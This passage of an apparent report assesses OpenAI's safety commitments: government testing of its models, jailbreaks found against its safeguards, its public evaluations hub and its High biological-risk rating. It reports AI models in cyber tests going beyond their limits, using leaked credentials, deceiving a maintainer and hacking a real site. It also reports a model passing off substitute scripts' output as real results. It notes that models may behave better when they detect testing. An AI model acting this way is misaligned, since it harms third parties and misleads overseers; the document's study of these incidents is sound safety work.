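The newspaper relied mostly on unnamed sources and reported on staff and outside groups in general, so its report does not establish that CAISI or UK AISI lost time. However, OpenAI did not deny that the tests had become shorter, and efficiency addresses only part of the complaint. Automation lets testers run a thousand questions faster, but it helps less with learning how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, which took up much of the institutes' time with o1. The GPT-4 tester's account also suggests that some dangers appear only after long exploration.

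Even if every detail of the report was right, OpenAI broke no published promise to the institutes, because the memorandum set no minimum period.

### Attacks on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In May 2025 UK AISI began a longer and closer kind of testing, looking for ways around the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping people make biological weapons. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and carry out tasks for its user. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

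OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, lists what the British team received: prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off particular defences on request, so that the team could test others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. In its memorandum with the US institute, as NIST announced it, OpenAI promised access to models but nothing this intrusive was mentioned. The extra access therefore counts more as goodwill than as a promise kept, although it probably made the testing much more useful.

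UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds, and that testers could reproduce them in early versions of the product. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system for further testing. CAISI also had early access to prototypes to work on these safeguards. The first tests used the older o3 model and an earlier set of protections.

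In September OpenAI said it had received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI. This figure is compatible with the earlier, smaller one because it covers a longer period, includes GPT-5, and counts weaknesses other than universal jailbreaks, such as faults in how OpenAI had configured its products. OpenAI responded to some reports with engineering changes, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

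OpenAI also reported that UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that, by the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary user who set off that many would probably lose their account before finishing the jailbreak.

It is hard to judge from these results how safe the products were. The testers found seven attacks, but they had advantages that a criminal would lack, so an outsider would have found fewer in the same time. On the other hand, they tested the safeguards with requests that OpenAI had chosen, and a different list might have exposed different weaknesses. UK AISI publicly confirmed the collaboration in its own post about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, published on 13 September 2025 according to its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*. OpenAI is the source for both the number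 of attacks and the statement that it patched them all.

In its work on ChatGPT Agent that July, CAISI examined a different danger, that an attacker might turn the agent against its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, they would have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

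OpenAI deserves credit for fixing the flaws quickly, but the fix does not show that early access protected customers, because people were already using the product. OpenAI's account omits how long the flaws had been there before CAISI found them. The case does support the other half of the memorandum, access after release, which is easy to overlook because a company gets more attention for tests before a launch. Without that access, CAISI might never have found flaws that OpenAI's own security testing had missed.

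### GPT-5.5: an attack in six hours, and a fix nobody checked

OpenAI again gave both institutes access to GPT-5.5 before releasing it in April 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, each received a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. It found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on finding software flaws, though CAISI's experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, when they worked with GPT-5.5 directly.

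OpenAI's models advanced greatly on UK AISI's cyber tests after o1. In 2024, only two of the institute's cyber tasks were at expert level, and o1 solved none above the level of someone with one to three years in the field. GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of a set of narrow expert-level tasks with five attempts at each, compared with about 71% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were wide, at 13 and 20 percentage points.

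GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in one of ten attempts. The simulation has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI thought this might mean the model could attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help once it had access. The simulation lacked active defenders and many of the protective tools found in real networks, and GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

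The published accounts of this result differ slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises the institute's own publication, reports two completions in ten attempts, while OpenAI's card reports one. Readers can see the discrepancy only because the institute published its own findings.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but UK AISI could not confirm that they worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI disclosed all of this in the system card, and The Decoder reported the jailbreak and the unverified changes based on UK AISI's account.

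OpenAI had other evidence that the final safeguards worked. It reported that they blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they sufficiently minimised the risk. But OpenAI released the model before the government team that had broken the safeguards most thoroughly could properly test the repaired version. It could have waited until the institute had a working copy.

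OpenAI broke no promise by launching GPT-5.5 before the institute had finished its work, since it had never given the institute a say over releases. The release is strong evidence that OpenAI gives government testers access and reports embarrassing results, and some evidence that it will not delay a launch to let them finish.

### GPT-5.6 and pressure from Washington

The US government was much more involved in the release of the next model, GPT-5.6, though not because of the 2024 memorandum. In June 2026 the Trump administration pressed OpenAI to release the model in stages, starting with organisations the government had approved. Fortune (2026) attributed the change in approach to concern in Washington about the cyber abilities of recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its strongest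 models.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had already been able to preview GPT-5.6's abilities. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

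CAISI ran more tests while the restrictions were in place, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), again citing a source familiar with the matter, reported that the administration cleared the model for wide release about two weeks after asking for the limits. A recent executive order had called for standards for such releases, but OpenAI said at the time that companies and officials were working without settled ones.

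Of all the releases with known government testing, GPT-5.6 has the clearest commercial cost, because OpenAI had to withhold a finished product from most of its customers. But the delay is weak evidence of OpenAI's willingness to keep voluntary promises, since the company accepted it under pressure and said openly that it disliked the arrangement. The episode also makes American testing after June 2026 weaker evidence of that willingness, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor's models off the market has strong reasons to let CAISI in, whatever it promised two years earlier.

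OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 system card that its own search for weaknesses in the model's safeguards was more intensive than for any earlier release.

### When the tests reached the real internet

Giving outsiders powerful models with weakened safeguards is also risky. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyber tests at two outside evaluators, UK AISI and the private security company Irregular.

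UK AISI had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the models internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that block cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, models took actions against real people or organisations outside the simulation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

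GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view, and opened accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server holding attack material reachable from the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and there is no evidence that anyone else's system contacted it. UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The institute took much of the blame. It had not told the models which uses of the internet were allowed, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without going outside the permitted area. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff contained it within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next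 day.

The models tested at Irregular were supposed to have no internet connection and were told they had none, but a configuration error connected them. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and notified those affected. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

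Critics thought UK AISI should have seen the danger. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some said the models obviously should not have had open internet access, particularly after OpenAI models broke out of an earlier test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Others answered that nobody should be surprised when a model told to hack its way to a goal does so. The same page says UK AISI released some of the prompts it had used, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after their own incidents.

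The incident is useful evidence about the access promise because neither organisation would have staged it for publicity. Both report that a government tester was working with GPT-5.6 Sol while its cyber filters were off. The tests began after the model's wide release, so they confirm access after launch but don't show whether UK AISI had the model beforehand.

The incident may also affect how much access outsiders get. OpenAI said it would review how it approves outside tests that involve internet connections or reduced safeguards, and how it sets rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. Later in August, it said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. UK AISI announced tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said it planned an independent review by METR. These precautions are sensible, but if OpenAI gains more say over how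 outsiders test its models, the tests become less independent, and OpenAI could cite security to discourage experiments it finds awkward. Nothing so far indicates that it has done this.

### Who reports the results

The record of early access covers at least six releases, but it is uneven, and much of it depends on what OpenAI has chosen to publish.

| Release | Known government testing | Main sources |
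|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Both institutes tested its capabilities before release. | The institutes' joint report, 13 days after release |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Both institutes worked on biological safeguards before release. CAISI attacked the released product. | OpenAI's system card and September 2025 account |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK AISI tested its biological safeguards up to release. | OpenAI's September 2025 account |
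| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Both institutes tested its capabilities before release, and UK AISI tested its cyber safeguards. | OpenAI's system card, and UK AISI's own publication |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | CAISI tested it before wide release. UK AISI tested it afterwards. | Axios, from an unnamed source, and UK AISI's incident report |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI tested its behaviour in simulations. | UK AISI, 25 days after release |

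UK AISI has also reported cyber scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex as comparisons for GPT-5.5. It must have tested both, but the scores do not show whether it did so before release.

OpenAI disclosed in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that private testers sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves what they publish, so it matters who wrote a report. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it uses these terms to protect secrets and check facts, that it offers to pay testers, and that payment never depends on the results. Readers of these reports still cannot know what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

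OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from these assessments, so the excerpts do not show what terms the institutes have accepted. The institutes' publications are a better guide. UK AISI has published results that a company would not want published, including the six-hour jailbreak. It has also withheld some findings, such as its biology results for o1, possibly for good security reasons.

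UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra is the strongest sign of its independence. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, it wrote in the system card that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and keeping to what it was authorised to do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models did.

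Both results may be correct, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse when attacking someone else's software would help it complete a hard task. But customers who decided to use Astra in its first three weeks had only the more favourable result available.

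## The public safety evaluations hub

System cards describe a model as it was at launch, and the government institutes have published findings on only some of OpenAI's models. On 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page meant to give the public a more continuous record. Readers could choose a safety test and compare the scores of several OpenAI models.

Earlier that day, the American business broadcaster CNBC had published an article in which experts warned that the big AI companies were neglecting safety, republished by Newsio as *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025). CNBC had contacted OpenAI well before publishing that article, according to its report on the launch, which NBC Miami carried as *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*. OpenAI therefore had time to prepare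 a response.

OpenAI may have timed the launch to soften the coverage, but the order of events doesn't prove it. A page comparing several models takes preparation, and OpenAI had other criticism to answer. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, mentioned reports of rushed testing, missing technical reports, and OpenAI's withdrawal in late April of an overly agreeable GPT-4o update. Whatever the motive, the page would be useful only if OpenAI maintained it after the criticism died down.

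### What the tests measured

The page covered four groups of tests, all of them on text.

| Group | What the model had to do | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Avoid producing content that breaks OpenAI's policies, while still answering harmless requests | A standard set and a harder "challenge" set |
| Jailbreaks | Stay within the policies when a prompt is designed to defeat its safety training | StrongReject, an academic benchmark, and prompts collected from human testers |
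| Hallucinations | Answer factual questions correctly without searching the web | SimpleQA, with 4,000 short questions, and PersonQA, with questions about people |
| Instruction hierarchy | Follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict | Conflicting messages, a maths tutor test, and protected phrases and passwords |

For disallowed content, OpenAI used an automatic grader to produce two scores. The first, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. The second, "not_overrefuse", is the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Readers need both because a model that refused every request would be useless but still get a perfect score on the first.

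The StrongReject score, called "goodness@0.1", is stricter than an average across all the jailbreak techniques tried. For each forbidden request, it measures how safely the model behaves against the most effective tenth of those techniques. If testers tried 30 techniques on a request, for example, only the three that worked best would count. This is sensible because attackers can keep using whatever works.

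The instruction hierarchy ranks system messages first, then messages from an application's developer, then messages from its user. 이's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a set of slides for a seminar at Seoul National University, describes the more specific tests. In one, the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. In another, the model must not reveal a phrase or password in its system message.

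### Reading a score

A copy of the hub hosted outside OpenAI's site preserves the page's text but no scores. The ChatGPT Agent card of July 2025 has results from some of the same tests. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 0.914 and a hallucination rate of 0.079 for ChatGPT Agent. On 4,000 questions, those rates would mean about 3,656 right answers and 316 wrong ones, with the remaining 28 or so presumably left unanswered.

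With web browsing on, o3 had an accuracy of 0.954 and a hallucination rate of 0.046. These add up to 1, so o3 attempted nearly every question and still made fewer mistakes. Both numbers matter, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often, which may also lower its accuracy.

Test conditions also affect the scores. ChatGPT Agent could always search the web, so OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that also had web search, and noted that this version did better than the one in o3's system card. The hub's hallucination scores came from models without browsing, so they measure what a model can recall unaided. ChatGPT users with search switched on should expect fewer errors.

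### What the page left out

OpenAI described the results as a "subset" of its safety evaluations and a "snapshot", and told readers to also consult the system cards and Preparedness assessments. The most serious omission was dangerous capabilities, which none of the four groups of evaluations measured. A reader could compare how reliably two models refused to write hateful content, but could not learn whether either would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The page therefore covered everyday chatbot failures and almost nothing that would determine whether OpenAI could release a model under its Preparedness Framework.

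None of the groups measured excessive agreement with users either, although OpenAI had just had to withdraw the GPT-4o update because of it. They also did not cover images or the mistakes a model can make while operating a web browser.

Engadget objected that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share, so nobody could be sure the page included all of the company's concerns. Outsiders can check part of the page, because SimpleQA and StrongReject are public and researchers can run them on any OpenAI model they can still access. PersonQA and the detailed contents of the disallowed-content sets were not public when the hub opened. OpenAI said in the page's FAQ that it would release more of its evaluations over time, but gave no date.

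The page gave the public at least some safety results for GPT-4.1, which never got a system card. Engadget listed the model among those whose results readers could see.

### The promise to keep it current

No earlier promise required OpenAI to open the page. At the launch, OpenAI promised to update it, and this is the promise that can be tested. There are two versions of its wording.

In the copy of the page, OpenAI promises to "update the hub periodically". CNBC and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quoted the same sentence on launch day, and OpenAI used the word "periodically" in its post on X. But Wiggers quoted OpenAI as intending to update the hub with "major model updates". A launch-day article from Investing.com, *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), gives the same schedule as Wiggers. Investing.com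 produced the article with the help of AI and only paraphrased the page, so Wiggers's direct quotation is better evidence.

The Investing.com article follows the page closely, but it mentions major model updates where the copy has "periodically". OpenAI may have changed the sentence during the day or used both phrases in different places. If OpenAI promised to update the page with each major model, it should have posted scores there for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for each of its main successors soon after release. With a promise of only periodic updates, OpenAI could leave the page unchanged for a year and still claim to have kept its promise.

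### Whether OpenAI updated it

The record of updates is too thin to establish which models OpenAI added, when it added them, or when it last changed the page.

The copy of the page has a "last updated" date of 14 May 2025 and no changelog. The date is doubtful because the first group of tests is called "Disallowed content" in the copy, whereas Tom's Guide at the launch and 이 on 20 May both called it "Harmful content". OpenAI probably reworded the page after the launch without changing the date, unless the copy is inaccurate.

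*OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an undated tutorial that summarises the page, provides better evidence of a later change. It lists a set of tests called Production Benchmarks, which do not appear in the copy, and a variant of SimpleQA called "simpleqa-verified". OpenAI described the Production Benchmarks as new in the ChatGPT Agent card of 17 July 2025, so the tutorial probably summarises a version of the page from that month or later. The tutorial does not list the models on the page.

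OpenAI therefore seems to have revised the page at least once, which is some evidence that it did not abandon the project straight after launch. But one revision of the tests doesn't show that OpenAI later added new models' scores, so the promise doesn't count as demonstrably kept. It isn't evidence of a broken promise either. The uncertainty is partly due to the format, because overwriting a web page removes the evidence of what was on it before.

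Keeping the promise would also have taken little work. OpenAI already ran these tests for its system cards and internal decisions, so an update mainly meant copying the results to another page.

### The Deployment Safety Hub

By May 2026, OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a newer site, the deployment safety hub, which is the company's online collection of system cards. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps dated copies of companies' web pages, has copies from May, August and September with the link "Explore the deployment safety hub".

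OpenAI describes the newer site, the Deployment Safety Hub, as covering "how deployed models perform in evaluations", which is close to the purpose of the 2025 page. The Hub has become the more prominent of the two and may have replaced the older page in practice. It is unclear whether OpenAI formally retired the older page, because OpenAI does not state on the Hub's front page that one replaced the other, and the safety page's link does not settle the question.

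The newer site is much broader. It includes dangerous-capability results, which the 2025 page lacked, and cards for image and voice products. It also has some charts that compare models, including OpenAI's chart of hallucination rates for three versions of GPT-5 and two older models. Its main drawback is that OpenAI organises it by release. To follow one test across two years of models, a reader has to open many cards and check whether the test stayed the same, work that the 2025 page was meant to save.

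OpenAI has published some of the promised ongoing results in its system cards. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October, after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The hub was supposed to provide this kind of safety report on models that changed after launch. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI tested the latest versions of older models for comparison and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those published at launch.

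### Tests that models have outgrown

A test becomes less informative when every model scores almost perfectly on it. Researchers call such a test saturated, and OpenAI acknowledged the problem on the hub. eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is Making AI Models More* (2025) quoted the acknowledgment five days after the launch.

Two months later OpenAI stated in the ChatGPT Agent card that its standard disallowed-content test no longer gave "a useful signal of incremental changes". ChatGPT Agent had a perfect score in six of the eight categories, and its lowest score was 0.988. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the test and would use the Production Benchmarks instead. These consist of longer conversations, with several exchanges between user and model, that represent how people use the product. The difference was large:

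| Category | Standard test, ChatGPT Agent | Harder test, ChatGPT Agent | Harder test, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |
| Non-violent illegal activity | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| Violent illegal activity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |

Each figure is the share of answers that the grader did not find unsafe. On the standard test, ChatGPT Agent and o3 did equally well. On the harder test, ChatGPT Agent did better in all eleven categories, by as much as 14 percentage points. Readers with only the standard scores would have concluded that both models had solved the problem and missed ChatGPT Agent's improvement over o3.

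The harder test can also reveal when a model gets slightly worse, which a saturated test could easily miss. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content.

These lower scores come from conversations that OpenAI deliberately chose because its models still had room to improve on them, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average use. ChatGPT Agent's score of 0.826 for illegal activity therefore does not mean that it gave unsafe answers to 17% of the questions people asked on that subject. Because OpenAI replaced the test, readers also cannot trace a continuous trend from the models of early 2025 to those of 2026.

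A model can also outgrow a test when its answers are more accurate than the answer key, because the test then marks better answers wrong. OpenAI found that ChatGPT Agent scored below o3 on SimpleQA partly because its more thorough research exposed possible errors in the key, including cases where Wikipedia may have been wrong.

OpenAI has since tried to measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it piloted a check based on recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which is meant to show how a new model behaves in realistic conversations before any customer uses it.

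The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether these simulations predicted how often a released model would misbehave. Where the rate of a problem had changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulations were more accurate than the challenging prompts in all four comparisons. They were also more accurate than assuming the new model would behave like the old one in eight of eleven such comparisons. Models took the simulations for tests about as often as they took real conversations for tests, which was not true of the traditional evaluations. This matters because a model may behave better than usual when it knows it is being tested.

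The more realistic method is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on private conversations. As a substitute, OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. Estimates based on WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 conversations, an outside researcher might estimate one in 3,000 or one in 30,000. That is accurate enough to catch an unreported tenfold increase, but not to check a claim that a new model is slightly safer than the last.

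## The decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as a High biological risk

OpenAI could keep most of its promises about scorecards, government testing and public test results by sharing information. The Preparedness Framework also required OpenAI to restrict dangerous products. OpenAI first applied the framework's rules for High-risk products on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk.

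ChatGPT Agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that clicked and typed in a web browser. It could also run code and, with permission, read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. Its model belonged to the same family as o3. OpenAI marketed it as an assistant for everyday chores such as booking restaurants and filling in spreadsheets, but the same abilities could help someone gather scattered technical literature on dangerous viruses.

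### What OpenAI decided

In the system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI described the High threshold in biology as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm". It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group and called the decision precautionary.

News coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. Nolan first wrote that the rating meant the model can help novices, then quoted two OpenAI employees who said the company had not established this. One of them, Boaz Barak, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. He said OpenAI worried about biology in particular because the materials for a biological weapon are easier to get than those for a nuclear one, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge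 and laboratory skill.

OpenAI justified acting without proof by arguing that small gains add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the previous one can conclude every time that nothing important has changed, even though several such steps together may turn a model that is useless to a novice into a dangerous one. The framework guards against the same mistake by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

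The decision was expected. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was adding safeguards as its models improved and would host a biodefence summit in July. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach the High level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025).

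OpenAI had therefore published both the rule and a warning before it acted. But the rule required safeguards only for models judged to be High, and the framework left that judgment to OpenAI. If OpenAI had judged ChatGPT Agent to be just short of High and released it under lighter rules, no outsider could have proved a breach from the evidence then available. By choosing the High label, OpenAI took on a duty it could probably have avoided.

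### The capability evidence

OpenAI tested how much the model knew about dangerous biology and how well it could solve laboratory problems. Where relevant, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of the model. Three of the tests had human scores for comparison.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below both human scores | 54% for the experts' consensus, 42% for the median expert |
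| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above 63% but not above 80% | 80% for the experts' consensus, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
| 350 questions on problems in virology experiments | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | 40% on average |

In the first test, each question described a published protocol containing a serious error, along with the failed result, and the task was to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the human scores. The second test covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work or by knowing others who have done it. OpenAI wrote these questions with Gryphon Scientific and never published them. A consensus score counts the experts' most common answer to each question, which is a demanding standard because individual mistakes tend to be outvoted.

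ChatGPT Agent did worse than a typical expert at diagnosing failed experiments, but better than about four-fifths of experts on tacit knowledge. The format may explain part of the gap, since the tacit knowledge test was multiple-choice, which lets a model recognise or guess the right option, while the other test was open-ended. The virology test is little help in judging the model's biological risk, because even GPT-4o scored above the human average, and OpenAI had rated that model low for biological threats in 2024.

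SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also examined ChatGPT Agent. Eight of its staff found the model about as capable as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. The difference was clearest on ten very hard questions that required thorough literature searches. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

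This result is weaker evidence of general progress than it seems. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, to find out whether the new model could answer any of them. A model with the same overall ability as o3 but different strengths would probably also have beaten o3 on these questions, and ten questions is a small sample. ChatGPT Agent failed, as o3 had, on 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio had chosen in a similar way. It scored below o3 in two further tests, but its behaviour had apparently changed during testing, and it was answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length.

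SecureBio's practical tasks also gave mixed results. ChatGPT Agent designed DNA fragments for a common assembly technique almost perfectly in nearly every run. It partly succeeded at a computer-based exercise in acquiring a pathogen despite controls meant to prevent it, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a specialist design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. A novice might not notice the deception and could lose a lot of time.

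Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours questioning the model. They found that it gave more accurate references to obscure publications than earlier models did and could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered knowledge and troubleshooting questions about as well as a specialist but was less reliable at operating tools. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of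 dollars. The experts thought the main danger was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

As with o1, none of this measures novice uplift directly, because OpenAI mostly compared the model with experts or asked experts for their opinion. A model could know more than most PhDs while its users still failed in the laboratory, or know less than an expert and still greatly help a novice. The tests in the card cannot show which was true of ChatGPT Agent, so OpenAI was right to describe the question as open.

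A separate exercise tested the more serious danger that the model could help people create new kinds of weapon. Specialists at Signature Science, a national security and life sciences company, tried to design new threats with the model's help. They found that it could summarise published research but did not significantly help them design something new, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of their sessions Critical.

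### Praise, and the question of o3

Some biosecurity specialists welcomed the decision. Nikki Teran, a consultant for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence of risk and for publishing so much about its tests. But in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran added that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller answers, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user.

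The main objection to the decision is that it came too late. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the new framework, and rated the model below High. Three months later, it described its previous models as already on the cusp of High, but did not explain which result had kept o3 below that threshold.

Several later figures make the omission harder to defend. In the system card for GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI published SecureBio's scores for o3 and for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5:

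| SecureBio test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |

The experts answered questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and o3 still scored far above them in all three tests. It also remained the best of OpenAI's models on tacit knowledge, ahead of ChatGPT Agent and gpt-5-thinking. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing scored 43% on the protocol test, one point above the median expert. It published a lower figure in July, after further work to remove answers that the model could have looked up.

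This evidence has the same limits as the evidence on ChatGPT Agent. Beating virologists in a written test does not prove that o3 could guide a novice through months of laboratory work. SecureBio also found that ChatGPT Agent's ability to combine many sources gave it qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user, which is a reasonable ground for OpenAI to treat ChatGPT Agent differently from o3.

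This defence does not explain the rating of GPT-5. SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3 in biology, slightly weaker on some tests and slightly stronger on others, but OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI wrote that it did this mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates, which might be more capable. By that standard o3 should have had the same rating in April, since OpenAI was already expecting stronger successors by June.

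The decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as a High biological risk was cautious, because OpenAI accepted extra duties while the evidence about the model was still ambiguous. But it was also late, since o3 had most of the same knowledge and had already been on sale for three months. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had also acted earlier, activating new precautions against biological and nuclear misuse when it released Claude 4 in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

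The timing also makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices. By July the company had spent more than a year on biological safeguards, and UK AISI had been attacking prototypes of them since May. A High rating for o3 in April might have forced OpenAI to hold the model back until those safeguards were ready. With ChatGPT Agent, it could apply the rating and launch the product on the same day. No public evidence shows that OpenAI delayed the rating until it was convenient, but the decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had made it before the safeguards were ready.

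### How long the precaution lasted

OpenAI continued to take this precaution with later models. After gpt-5-thinking, it treated GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High in biology. In 2026 it did the same with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised model for the life sciences, according to that model's system card.

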